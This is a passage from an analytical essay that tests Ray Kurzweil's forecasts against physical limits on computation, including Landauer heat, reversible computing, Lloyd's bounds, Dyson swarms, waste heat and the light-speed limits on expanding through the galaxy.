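The limits on speed and memory would be generous even at a tiny fraction of these values, but heat is a much tighter limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The fundamental laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference must survive somewhere, in practice in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, so at temperature T the computer releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Sandberg (1999) notes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that it is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space.

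Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate has two inputs and gives 1 only if both are 1. If it gives 0, nobody can tell from the output which of the other three combinations went in.

Today's chips are far from the limit. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 1.5 × 10^16 operations on 4-bit numbers per second at 1,400 watts, so each operation takes about 10^-13 joules, some 30 million times the Landauer limit for a single bit. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will take 42 years to close that gap. But each operation erases many bits, so the limit would arrive sooner, in about 31 years if an operation erases a hundred bits.

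On Kurzweil's timetable, computing would reach the limit earlier. He dates the Singularity to 2045 on the assumption that the world will add 10^35 cps in that year. If each calculation erased only one bit at room temperature, the new machines would need 2.9 × 10^14 watts, roughly fourteen times the power humanity now gets from all sources. So the Singularity, like the saturation of the solar system, needs computers that erase far less than one bit per calculation.

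### Computing without erasing

Such computers are possible in principle. An operation that loses no information has no minimum heat output. NOT is an example, because anyone who knows the output also knows the input. AND loses information, but engineers can build it into a larger gate that does not.

The Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original values, so the gate loses no information. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. With other input values, the gate can perform NOT or copy a bit, and these three operations are enough to build any digital computer.

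The remaining problem is that a computer would eventually have to erase its intermediate results to make room. Charles Bennett found the solution in 1973. The computer keeps every intermediate result while it works out the answer, copies the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state. Only erasing the final answer has to release heat. This method takes extra time and memory, though Sandberg reports that the time needs to grow only in proportion to the original and the memory only slightly faster than proportionally.

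Reversible electronics has existed in laboratories for decades. An ordinary chip dumps the electrical charge that represents a bit whenever the bit changes, while a reversible one returns most of the energy to the power supply. Around 2000, Lloyd cited several circuits that wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated a test chip that recovers part of its energy, but commercial processors still work irreversibly. One reason is that moving charge wastes less energy the more slowly it moves, so a reversible circuit has to run more slowly to save energy. Quantum computers also use reversible operations, but correcting their frequent errors is irreversible.

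Kurzweil writes that computation, which he expects to drive everything important, "appears to require no energy". He then qualifies this, because reading out answers and correcting errors produce heat. That heat would be minor for an ordinary computer, but whether it is minor at 10^42 calculations per second depends on how often errors occur.

### How smart is a rock?

Kurzweil gets the figure of 10^42 from a kilogram of ordinary rock, which contains about 10^25 atoms. The atoms move, share electrons and change their magnetic states. He estimates that their condition at any moment represents at least 10^27 bits and that each bit changes at least 10^15 times per second, which gives 10^42 changes per second. The rock needs no power supply and gives off no noticeable heat, so Kurzweil concludes that a computer could do the same if engineers organised its particles "in a more purposeful manner".

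The estimate of 10^15 changes per second is a reasonable upper limit. Faster changes involve more energy than the bonds between atoms can withstand, so Sandberg gives the same figure as the point at which molecules start to break up. Lloyd also uses it, but with one bit per atom, and gets 10^40 operations per second for ordinary matter. Kurzweil's result is a hundred times higher only because he assumes that each atom holds 100 bits.

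As evidence, Kurzweil cites researchers at the University of Oklahoma who stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms, using the magnetic orientation, or spin, of their nuclei. But each spin has only two settings, so at most 19 bits can be read from a single molecule. The experiment could exceed this limit because it read an average signal from a vast number of identical molecules. In a 2005 review of the book on the website Fourmilab, John Walker also doubted that anyone could reliably store even one bit per atom.

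The entropy of real rock gives a more direct check. A kilogram of quartz at room temperature has an entropy of about 690 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 7 × 10^25 bits, or about 2.4 bits per atom. Kurzweil's figure for the rock's memory is therefore about fourteen times too high, even if an engineer could use every detail of its atomic motion.

His figure for the rock's activity is further off. In quantum mechanics, a system in its lowest energy state does not change, even though atoms are usually pictured with moving electrons. Nearly all the electrons in a cold rock are in such a state. Only energy above the lowest level can drive change, and a kilogram of quartz at room temperature has about 115,000 joules of it. By Lloyd's formula, that energy allows at most 7 × 10^38 changes per second, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

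A computer could use more energy than a rock contains, and the same formula gives the minimum it would need. For 10^42 operations per second, that is 170 million joules per kilogram, nearly three times the energy needed to break a kilogram of diamond into separate atoms. If the formula applies, a computer made of ordinary matter can't reach that speed. Lloyd's 10^40 would need 1.7 million joules per kilogram, about 40 per cent of the energy in a kilogram of TNT, and solid matter might conceivably hold that much.

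### From motion to computation

Even a correct count of state changes would not be a count of calculations. To compute with atoms, an engineer has to put them into a chosen starting state, make them interact in a chosen order and read the result. A rock's atoms change state, but nobody can use them to add two numbers. They compute in the sense that Lloyd describes in his paper on the universe, where most operations are just particles moving and interacting, and the universe is "computing" its own evolution.

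Kurzweil's inference has some support. Lloyd points out that almost any interaction between particles can perform logic if someone can control it, including the ordinary electrical force between two charged particles. Computation doesn't require silicon chips, and small quantum computers already store bits on single atoms.

However, some matter must be used for control, because the atoms that select, move and read a bit cannot all store bits of their own. Sandberg describes a memory designed by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, which marks each bit by a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a carbon chain. Including the reading devices, it needs about ten atoms per bit, whereas Kurzweil assumes a hundred bits per atom. Reading such a large memory would also take a long time. At 10^12 bits per second, a computer would need thousands of years to read 10^23 bits once, and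 that number is only a hundredth of the number of atoms in a kilogram. A machine on this scale would need an enormous number of parallel channels.

Kurzweil acknowledges that not all of an object's computation is useful, and defines "computational efficiency" as the share that is. If a simpler method would give the same result, he counts only the calculations that method needs. He credits a rock with about 1 useful cps out of a possible 10^42, because dropping it shows how long it takes to fall, so its efficiency is 10^-42. A brain performs 10^16 useful cps out of the same maximum, so its efficiency is 10^-26. Their memory efficiencies are 10^-24 for the rock and 10^-14 for the brain. He concludes that brains are closer to rocks than to the best possible computer, so technology has a great deal of room to improve.

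The definition is clear, but the result depends on the figure of 10^42. With Lloyd's 10^40 for ordinary matter, the brain's efficiency is a hundred times higher. The definition also doesn't account for energy. A machine at body temperature, running on the 10 watts that a brain uses for signalling, could erase about 3.4 × 10^21 bits per second. If each calculation erased one bit, that would be 340,000 times what the brain does by Kurzweil's estimate. This covers fewer than six of the 26 orders of magnitude, and reversible computing would have to supply the rest.

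### Heat and errors at 10^42

Suppose a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would release about 3 × 10^21 watts of heat, some 17,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The computer would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible.

Errors make this very difficult. Correcting an error means turning a wrong state into the right one, which erases the difference between them. Kurzweil accepts this and gives the example of one error in every 10^10 operations, which would reduce the heat by a factor of 10^10. That would still leave 300 billion watts, about the output of 300 large power stations, in an object the size of a laptop.

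A one-litre cube at 1,000 kelvin, about as hot as molecular machinery could stand, radiates roughly 3,400 watts. Erasing a bit at that temperature releases 9.6 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so the cube could radiate the heat from about 3.6 × 10^23 erasures per second. At most one operation in 3 × 10^18 could go wrong. Pumping coolant through the machine would relax this requirement, but the coolant would take up space.

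Thermal errors are not the main obstacle. Sandberg explains that each bit sits behind an energy barrier, and the chance of random thermal motion pushing it over falls exponentially as the barrier rises. With a barrier of 10^-19 joules, roughly the strength of a molecular bond, the exponential factor at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-11. Doubling the barrier reduces it to 10^-21. A reversible computer can use high barriers without giving off more heat, because it recovers the energy.

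However, raising the barriers does little about faults such as cosmic ray damage or design mistakes. Data from outside is another problem, because the computer cannot clear it from memory by running the outside world backwards. This problem would be smaller for a machine that takes in little data relative to the amount of computing it does.

The absolute limit is even less practical. Lloyd calculated that at 5 × 10^50 operations per second, the one-kilogram computer would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much power as the Sun produces. He concluded that the computer would have to run slower than the absolute limit.

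### Does energy limit speed at all?

Some physicists doubt that Lloyd's formula is a limit on computation. Older versions of the idea had a poor reputation. Sandberg quotes Landauer's remark that anyone can write such a formula on a napkin, and "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Margolus and Levitin's theorem is sound, but it limits how fast a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting one, and Lloyd also assumes that every operation must reach such a state.

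*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that breaks this assumption. It includes a clock that records how far the calculation has got. The computer is in a superposition of many steps, spread over a band about as wide as the whole calculation. The band moves forward by only a tiny part of its width at each step, so the state hardly changes from one step to the next.

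Jordan adds idle steps before and after the calculation so that the computer doesn't start with some of the work already done. The band starts among the first idle steps and finishes among the last. In one example, each end has twice as many idle steps as the calculation has real ones, and a final measurement finds the completed answer at least 88 per cent of the time. However long the calculation is, the computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states. The number of operations for a given amount of energy and time can therefore exceed Lloyd's limit by any factor. The physicist Nikolai Sinitsyn has also disputed the limit.

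Jordan's result exposes a gap in Lloyd's argument, but it does not show how to build a faster computer. If the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, Jordan's longer calculations need less energy but do not run faster. Running them faster with the same energy would require stronger and stronger forces. Jordan suggests that a cap on those forces might restore a speed limit, and leaves open whether such a computer could survive noise and faulty parts.

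The time signals take to travel also limits computing speed. Atoms in a solid are about 2 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to cover that distance. Neighbouring atoms could therefore interact at most about 10^18 times per second, or roughly 10^43 operations per second for a kilogram. Kurzweil's figure of 10^42 is below this limit, so Jordan's result weakens the energy objection to it, but the objections from memory, chemical bonds and heat remain.

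The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. Physicists still use Lloyd's formula, however. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) presents it as a consequence of the theorem and says that quantum computers reach the limit, if one counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic. The formula remains a good guide for the designs engineers use, in which each step changes the state substantially.

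### A mechanical computer

Drexler also designed a much more modest computer, which Kurzweil describes as conservative. It uses tiny sliding rods instead of electronics, and the position of one rod determines whether another can move. Springs store the energy, and after each calculation the rods return to where they started, which makes the process reversible. A cubic centimetre would hold a trillion processors, each performing about a billion calculations per second, for a total of 10^21 cps. That is as much as 100,000 human brains by Kurzweil's estimate, or nearly 70,000 GB300 chips.

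This design is slow by molecular standards because the rods cannot move faster than sound travels through them, about 17 kilometres per second in diamond. The low speed makes heat manageable. Even if every calculation erased one bit, a cubic centimetre would release only about 3 watts at the Landauer limit. If each erased a thousand bits, it would release about 3,000 watts, so the computer would benefit from partial reversibility without needing to be fully reversible. Nobody has built such a computer, and building one would require the kind of molecular manufacturing that Kurzweil expected by the late 2020s.

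The next table compares the figures for a kilogram of matter. The figure for Drexler's design is based on the density of diamond. The last two columns show when $1,000 would buy that much computing, first by Kurzweil's 2001 formula and then if the price-performance of AI chips keeps growing by 49 per cent a year.

| Computer | Operations per second per kilogram | Kurzweil's formula | At 49 per cent a year |
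|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's mechanical design | 3 × 10^23 | 2043 | about 2077 |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10^40 | 2075 | about 2173 |
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 10^42 | 2078 | about 2184 |
| Lloyd's absolute limit | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2090 | about 2235 |

Using Lloyd's 10^40 instead of Kurzweil's 10^42 would end growth only three years earlier on Kurzweil's curve and eleven years earlier at the recent rate. But if the practical ceiling is closer to the capacity of Drexler's design, growth within a fixed amount of matter would end about a century earlier at the recent rate, and a saturated solar system would have several quintillion times less computing power than Kurzweil expects.

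Kurzweil's premise that the limits are distant holds, since even the mechanical computer is far beyond anything in use. There is much less support for his idea that technology will approach or exceed 10^42 cps per kilogram. He argues that engineers will not have to get there in one leap, because a civilisation that has reached 10^42 will use its intelligence to find a way to 10^43, and then to 10^44. This assumes that a way exists at each stage. Lloyd, whose calculations Kurzweil relies on, noted that Moore's law would take 250 years to cover the forty orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the absolute limit, and thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

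### Smaller than atoms

Kurzweil also considers computers with parts smaller than atoms. Nanotechnology works at the scale of billionths of a metre, and he speculates about "picotechnology" and "femtotechnology", which would be a thousand and a million times finer. He notes that supposed limits have been overcome before, citing an early analysis that appeared to show jet aircraft could not work. But limits of that kind came from assumptions about engineering, while the difficulty at these smaller scales is that there is nothing to build with.

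Drexler makes this objection in a dialogue in Kurzweil's book. He doesn't see how known stable particles could form structures smaller than atoms without the pressure inside a collapsed star. Even there, they would form something like a lump of metal, but a million times denser. Kurzweil replies that physicists already manipulate subatomic particles in accelerators, and Drexler answers that smashing particles together produces debris, not machines.

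Sandberg examined how collapsed stars might be used for computing. The matter in a white dwarf is a lattice of atomic nuclei packed about a million times more densely than ordinary solids. Two kinds of carbon nucleus could represent 0 and 1, which would allow up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, but it is less clear how to process the bits. Neutron star matter is denser still, and its theoretical maximum is around 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre. Storing anything in it would require stable structures, and nobody knows whether it can form them. Kurzweil calls computing at these scales speculative and says that his projections for the Singularity do not depend on it.

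## Could the solar system be filled within two centuries?

If a kilogram of matter can perform 10^42 calculations per second, as Kurzweil believes, the solar system could support vastly more computing than exists today. He expects exponential growth to reach that capacity within about two centuries. His arithmetic is sound, but the date depends almost entirely on how fast computing grows. Once each kilogram is computing at its limit, further growth requires mining more matter and collecting more energy, and past computer prices are a poor guide to how quickly either can happen.

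### The arithmetic of saturation

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expects civilisation to have 10^60 cps in 2099. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil assumed that capacity grows at least a thousandfold per decade, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The time needed to reach a ceiling is then

years = log10(ceiling/start) / 0.3

The Earth's mass is 6 × 10^24 kilograms, so at 10^42 cps per kilogram its limit is 6 × 10^66 cps. That is 6.8 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and computing reaches it in about 23 years, by 2122. The solar system has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun, and computing reaches the limit for that mass around 2140.

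The starting point is very uncertain. Elsewhere in the same book, Kurzweil projects 10^60 cps per $1,000 by 2100, or 10^69 cps for a trillion dollars. The two figures differ by a factor of a billion, but growth of a thousandfold per decade would close that gap in only thirty years. The table shows how the dates depend on the starting point and the growth rate.

| Starting point | Growth | Earth's mass used up | Solar system's mass used up |
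|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula, $1 trillion a year | Double exponential | 2099 | 2106 |
| 10^60 cps in 2099 | Thousandfold per decade | 2122 | 2140 |
| 10^50 cps in 2099 | Thousandfold per decade | 2155 | 2173 |
| 10^23 cps in 2026 | Thousandfold per decade | 2172 | 2190 |
| 10^23 cps in 2026 | 49 per cent a year | 2279 | 2311 |
| 10^23 cps in 2026 | 10 per cent a year | about 3080 | about 3220 |

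The AI chips that companies bought in 2025 have a combined capacity of roughly 10^23 cps. Starting from this figure instead of Kurzweil's for 2099 lowers the starting point by fifteen orders of magnitude but delays saturation by only fifty years. The growth rate matters far more. At 49 per cent a year, the recent rate of improvement in AI chip performance per dollar, saturation takes more than a century longer than at a thousandfold per decade. At 10 per cent a year, it takes more than a thousand years longer.

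A lower limit on computation per kilogram gives the solar system less total capacity, so growth fills it sooner, and an early date does not imply a powerful computer. If the practical limit were that of Drexler's mechanical computer, about 3 × 10^23 cps per kilogram, growth of a thousandfold per decade would fill the solar system around 2129.

### More computers instead of better ones

So far, computing has grown mainly because engineers have made better chips. That kind of growth ends when matter reaches the limit of how much it can compute. By the formula that Kurzweil fitted in 2001, $1,000 would buy more computation by about 2090 than the laws of physics allow one kilogram of matter to perform. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy 2 × 10^16 kilograms of computers running at 10^42 cps per kilogram, and a computer with the mass of the Earth would cost about $260 billion. Kurzweil fitted the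 formula to improvements in machines, so it can't reliably predict the cost of such large amounts of matter.

From then on, capacity can double only if the mass of computers doubles. A civilisation with 10^60 cps would have 10^18 kilograms of computers, about a thousand times the mass of everything people have built so far. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil put the growth in the number of chips at 8.3 per cent a year. If the mass of computers grew at that rate after 2099, it would not reach the mass of the Earth until about 2295, or that of the solar system until about 2454. Kurzweil expects this outward growth to speed up once chips stop improving, but to meet his dates, it would have to reach 100 per cent a year.

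Using all of a planet's matter would also require lifting it against the planet's gravity, which takes a great deal of energy. The next table compares the date when Kurzweil's growth would use up each body with the time the Sun would take to supply that energy if all its output went to this.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Mass used up | Time for the Sun to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2117 | 80 minutes |
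| Earth | 6 × 10^24 | 2122 | about a week |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 2130 | about 200 years |
| Sun | 2 × 10^30 | 2140 | about 20 million years |

Once most of the Sun's output has been captured, there is enough energy to dismantle the rocky planets, but not the Sun itself on anything like Kurzweil's timetable. Reactors could fuse the Sun's hydrogen faster than the Sun does, but dismantling the Sun in the decade after 2130 would take about two million times its present power. Kurzweil's date of 2140 for filling the whole solar system is therefore wrong, even if 10^42 cps per kilogram is possible.

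A fairer target excludes the Sun and the planets' hydrogen and helium. Sandberg puts the remaining matter at 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms, which Kurzweil's growth would use up around 2126. Most of it is inside the giant planets, and the four rocky planets together hold only about 7 per cent of it.

### What the Sun can power

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At the Landauer limit, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second at room temperature. Kurzweil's forecast for 2099 is 10^60 calculations per second, nearly eight trillion times as many, so fewer than one calculation in seven trillion could erase a bit. Meeting the forecast would therefore require almost perfectly reversible computers by the end of this century, well before the solar system is filled.

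Without reversible computing, energy would run out long before matter. If each calculation in Drexler's design erased one bit, all the Sun's light could power only about 4 × 10^23 kilograms of such computers, less than 0.3 per cent of the matter in Sandberg's estimate. Kurzweil usually speaks of saturating matter and energy together, but in this case the solar system could use all its energy while nearly all its matter did no computing. That matter could still store data or be held in reserve.

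Colder computers can erase more bits with the same energy. Sandberg calculated the best size for a shell of computers that surrounds the Sun and cools itself by radiating heat. It would have a temperature of 6 kelvin, twice his figure for the temperature of space, and a radius about 4,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. He gives its capacity as 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second, but his formulas give about 3.5 × 10^48, which is 27 times the room-temperature figure. Even at one kilogram per square metre, the shell would have nearly three times the mass of the Sun. Sandberg also considers it far too large to be practical.

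### How fast energy use would have to grow

People used 183,230 terawatt-hours of energy in 2023, according to DevX's *Waste heat could doom advanced civilizations*. That is an average of 2.1 × 10^13 watts. The Sun's output is 18 trillion times greater, or about 44 doublings away. To reach that level within 200 years, energy use would have to double every four and a half years, or grow by about 16.5 per cent a year. Since 1800 it has grown by about 1.6 per cent a year on average, and at that rate 44 doublings would take nearly 2,000 years. At 2.3 per cent a year, they would take about 1,300 years.

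Data centres' electricity use is growing at almost the required rate. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026), and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). That is growth of 15.6 per cent a year, even though slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment are holding it back.

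But data centres can grow this fast only because they are still small. They use less than 0.3 per cent of the world's energy, so they can take a larger share without the total growing much. If they kept up this pace while total energy use grew at its historical rate, they would need the world's entire energy supply by the early 2070s. After that, the supply itself would have to grow ten times as fast as it has since 1800.

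Solar power shows that one source of energy can grow very fast for a long time. In 2008 Kurzweil wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* that solar power was doubling every two years and would therefore meet all energy needs within twenty years. Solar electricity has come close to doubling that often since then. However, the world generated only about 12 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2008, and ten doublings in twenty years would bring that to about 12,000, a fifteenth of the energy people used in 2023. Closing that gap would take another eight years if the doubling continued. As with saturation, the growth rate matters more than the starting point, but solar power has grown mostly by replacing other sources, which it cannot do forever.

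### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat is now tiny compared with sunlight and warms the planet far less than greenhouse gases do. But if energy use keeps growing exponentially, the heat will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, however clean the energy source. Balbi and Lingam calculated that this would take at most about 1,000 years at a growth rate of 1 per cent, as Universe Today's *Advanced civilizations will overheat their planets within 1000 years* reports.

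A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and warms until it radiates the same amount back into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so waste heat of about 1.8 times the absorbed sunlight would raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water. This ignores changes in clouds and water vapour, which would probably make this happen sooner.

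| Growth in energy use per year | Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Average surface reaches 100°C | Energy use equals the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 years | 930 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.3% | 180 years | 410 years | 1,300 years |
| 16.5% | 27 years | 61 years | 200 years |
| 100% | 6 years | 13 years | 44 years |

Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about one degree. On Kurzweil's timetable, waste heat would reach that level within three decades of the start of rapid growth.

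Solar panels on the ground avoid much of the problem, because most of the sunlight they collect would have become heat anyway. Kurzweil expected panels to meet the world's energy needs in 2030 by capturing 0.03 per cent of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But all the sunlight that reaches the planet is only about 8,000 times present energy use, and at 16.5 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach that limit in about sixty years. Either way, no more than the first 13 of the 44 doublings can happen on Earth. Waste heat does not rule out Kurzweil's forecast, but most of the growth would have to happen in space.

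### Computing in orbit

Companies have begun to test computing in space for more immediate reasons. A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Google estimated that these satellites could compete with data centres on the ground if launch costs fell below $200 per kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s.

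Space is cold, but satellites are hard to cool because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so they have to radiate all of it. The solar panels and radiators needed to run data centres in orbit would be large, but not absurdly so. Data centres now use an average of 55 billion watts. Supplying that much would take about 135 square kilometres of panels that are 30 per cent efficient. Getting rid of the heat would take at least 40 square kilometres of radiators at 60°C, radiating from both sides.

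Capturing all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would take 2.8 × 10^17 square kilometres of collectors. If they weighed one kilogram per square metre, launching them from Earth at $200 per kilogram would cost about 500 billion years of present world output. Cheaper rockets alone would therefore never be enough to surround the Sun with collectors. Factories would have to make them in space from material already there. Orbital data centres could still provide experience with power and cooling in space.

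### Building a Dyson swarm

Around 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A rigid shell would be unstable and need impossibly strong material, so engineers usually imagine a Dyson swarm, in which each collector follows its own orbit. Mercury is often proposed as the source of material. It has roughly enough mass to surround the Sun at the Earth's distance with collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre. Its gravity is also weak, and sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth.

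The work would start with a small set of machines that mine rock, refine it and make both solar collectors and more machines. The new collectors would power the new machines, so the system would grow exponentially. Starting from 100 tonnes, it would need about 61 doublings to reach the mass of the swarm. If each doubling took three years, it would finish within 200 years.

How fast the machines could spread would depend on how long they take to make their own weight in new machines, not on energy. Suppose making a kilogram of solar collector and putting it in place takes 300 million joules. If a square metre of collector weighs a kilogram and is 30 per cent efficient, it produces about 400 watts at the Earth's distance from the Sun, so it generates that much energy in about nine days.

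The machines would also have to make nearly every part themselves. Earth could supply computer chips and other hard-to-make parts early on, but supplying even 1 per cent of the finished swarm would take 2.8 × 10^21 kilograms of material, about twice the mass of the oceans. No one has yet built a machine, or set of machines, that can turn raw rock into a complete copy of itself. Living things do something similar, and the world's industry as a whole does it with human help, so there is no physical reason to think it impossible.

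### How quickly industry could copy itself

The best evidence on the speed of copying comes from existing industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in 2026, estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work but used today's production methods. It uses US government tables that show how much each of 398 sectors needs of inputs such as steel, electricity and machinery to produce its output. From these tables, it calculates the maximum growth rate of an economy that puts everything it makes into new factories, mines and power stations. For example, an economy whose annual net output equals half its capital could increase its capital by 50% in a year.

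The next table shows how the doubling time lengthens as the study includes more costs. Factories run around the clock, apart from normal maintenance.

| Cost included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 years |
| Mining at twice the present capital cost, and replacing fossil fuels | 1.0 year |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings | 1.2 years |
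| Part of output goes to consumption | 2.2 years |

At 2.2 years per doubling, today's energy use would reach the Sun's output in about 95 years, and the 100-tonne seed would complete a swarm in about 135 years. Both times are well within Kurzweil's two centuries, and neither requires any technological progress beyond that needed for full automation.

Most economists expect much slower growth than that would require. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists estimates that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth (Goldman Sachs) or 2.8 points (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek). The disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and accepts that such a forecast may be right.

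Robots are still a long way from replacing workers. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but for now it is limited to about 500,000 a year by the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a joint slowly and strongly. Total robot production doubles about every three years.

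*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still considered high confidence in such growth unwarranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks. That caution is even more appropriate for the solar system, because the US tables describe industry on a planet with air, water, rich ores and oil. They are good evidence for the first few doublings of the economy but weak evidence for the remaining forty or so. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that two doublings would largely exhaust the world's oil. With solar power and batteries instead, the economy would double about every year and a half, before allowing for delays and consumption. Waste heat becomes a problem after six doublings.

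Still, Kurzweil's date leaves a large margin for slower growth. Even if industry in space took twice as long to double as in the slowest case in the table, it could capture the Sun's output in about two centuries. It would lack many advantages of industry on Earth, but it would have constant sunlight and could dispose of far more heat.

Someone would also have to keep reinvesting for all that time. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the same research, discusses why competition makes restraint unstable. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the productive capacity of the second. This competitive pressure could keep growth going even if few people wanted a solar system full of machines. But a treaty, or a single power without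 serious rivals, could remove it, and two centuries is a long time for any political situation to last.

### Delays inside a planet-sized computer

Sandberg sketched three designs for computers on this scale, and Kurzweil uses two of them, Zeus and Uranos, in his 2005 book. Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A solid diamond sphere could not be much larger, because above a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure at its centre would break the bonds between atoms. Uranos is a Dyson swarm orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance.

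Zeus would consist mostly of wiring. Its processing units, which Sandberg calls nodes, are 0.3 millimetres across and form a layer only 1,350 metres deep, while the connections between them fill the interior. Sandberg counts 5 × 10^37 nodes, but a layer of that depth has room for only about 5 × 10^28, so he seems to have converted units incorrectly. Kurzweil repeats the larger number and estimates its capacity at up to 10^61 cps, which falls to about 10^52 when the number of nodes is corrected. A computer heavier than the Earth would then have only a hundred-millionth of the capacity Kurzweil expects civilisation to have in 2099.

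Zeus would also have to run extremely cold, at 4 kelvin. At that temperature it could radiate only about 10 billion watts, less than a fifth of what the world's data centres use today. That is enough power to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, so even at the corrected speed, only about one operation in 4 × 10^19 could erase a bit. Uranos is much warmer, but it draws on the Sun's energy and can erase about 8 × 10^45 bits per second.

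The speed of light limits how closely the parts of such a computer can work together. Each node in Zeus switches in a trillionth of a second, but light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, long enough for a node to switch about 30 billion times. In a human brain, a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, and a signal crosses the brain in about the same time. A delay of 30 billion neuron firings would last about a year. In Uranos, a message between distant nodes takes eleven minutes on average, which is about 21,000 years on the same scale.

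Sandberg suggests that a very large mind could still work if it were organised in levels. Small regions would react quickly by themselves, and slower processes would coordinate them over longer distances, much as people pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel the pain. In Uranos, the highest level would need at least several minutes to make a decision involving the whole swarm, during which each node would go through hundreds of trillions of steps. A solar system full of computers would therefore probably behave more like a civilisation of many minds than a single mind.

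## Could intelligence spread across the galaxy?

Once computers fill the solar system, they can add capacity only by using matter from elsewhere. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil concludes that a civilisation must then expand outward, and that it will quickly reach a speed "within a vanishingly small delta" of the fastest that information can travel. Nothing in known physics stops machines from spreading across the galaxy, but their growth could not stay exponential, because the speed of light limits how quickly they can reach new matter.

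### Where exponential growth ends

Suppose a civilisation uses everything within R light-years of the Sun, and its frontier moves outward at the speed of light. The volume inside the frontier is proportional to R³. Doubling that volume requires R to grow by about 26 per cent, because 1.26³ is about 2. That takes 0.26R years, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Growth slows further once the frontier reaches the top and bottom of the Milky Way's disc, which is about 1,000 light-years thick. After that, the frontier expands only sideways, so the number of stars within it grows as R² and takes about 0.41R years to double. The table assumes 0.14 stars per cubic parsec (about 35 cubic light-years), the local average that Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) use in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*.

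| Frontier (light-years from the Sun) | Stars inside | Shortest time to next doubling | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 2.6 years | 31% |
| 100 | 17,000 | 26 years | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | about 12 million | about 400 years | about 0.2% |
| 10,000 | about 1.3 billion | about 4,100 years | about 0.02% |

Kurzweil's rate of a thousandfold per decade runs into this limit almost at once. When a sphere's radius R, measured in light-years, grows by one light-year per year, its volume grows at a proportional rate of 3/R per year. A thousandfold per decade is a rate of 0.69 per year, which the expanding sphere can sustain only out to 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest stars. At 49 per cent a year, the limit is 7.5 light-years. Better computers can't make up the difference, because at saturation they have little room left to improve.

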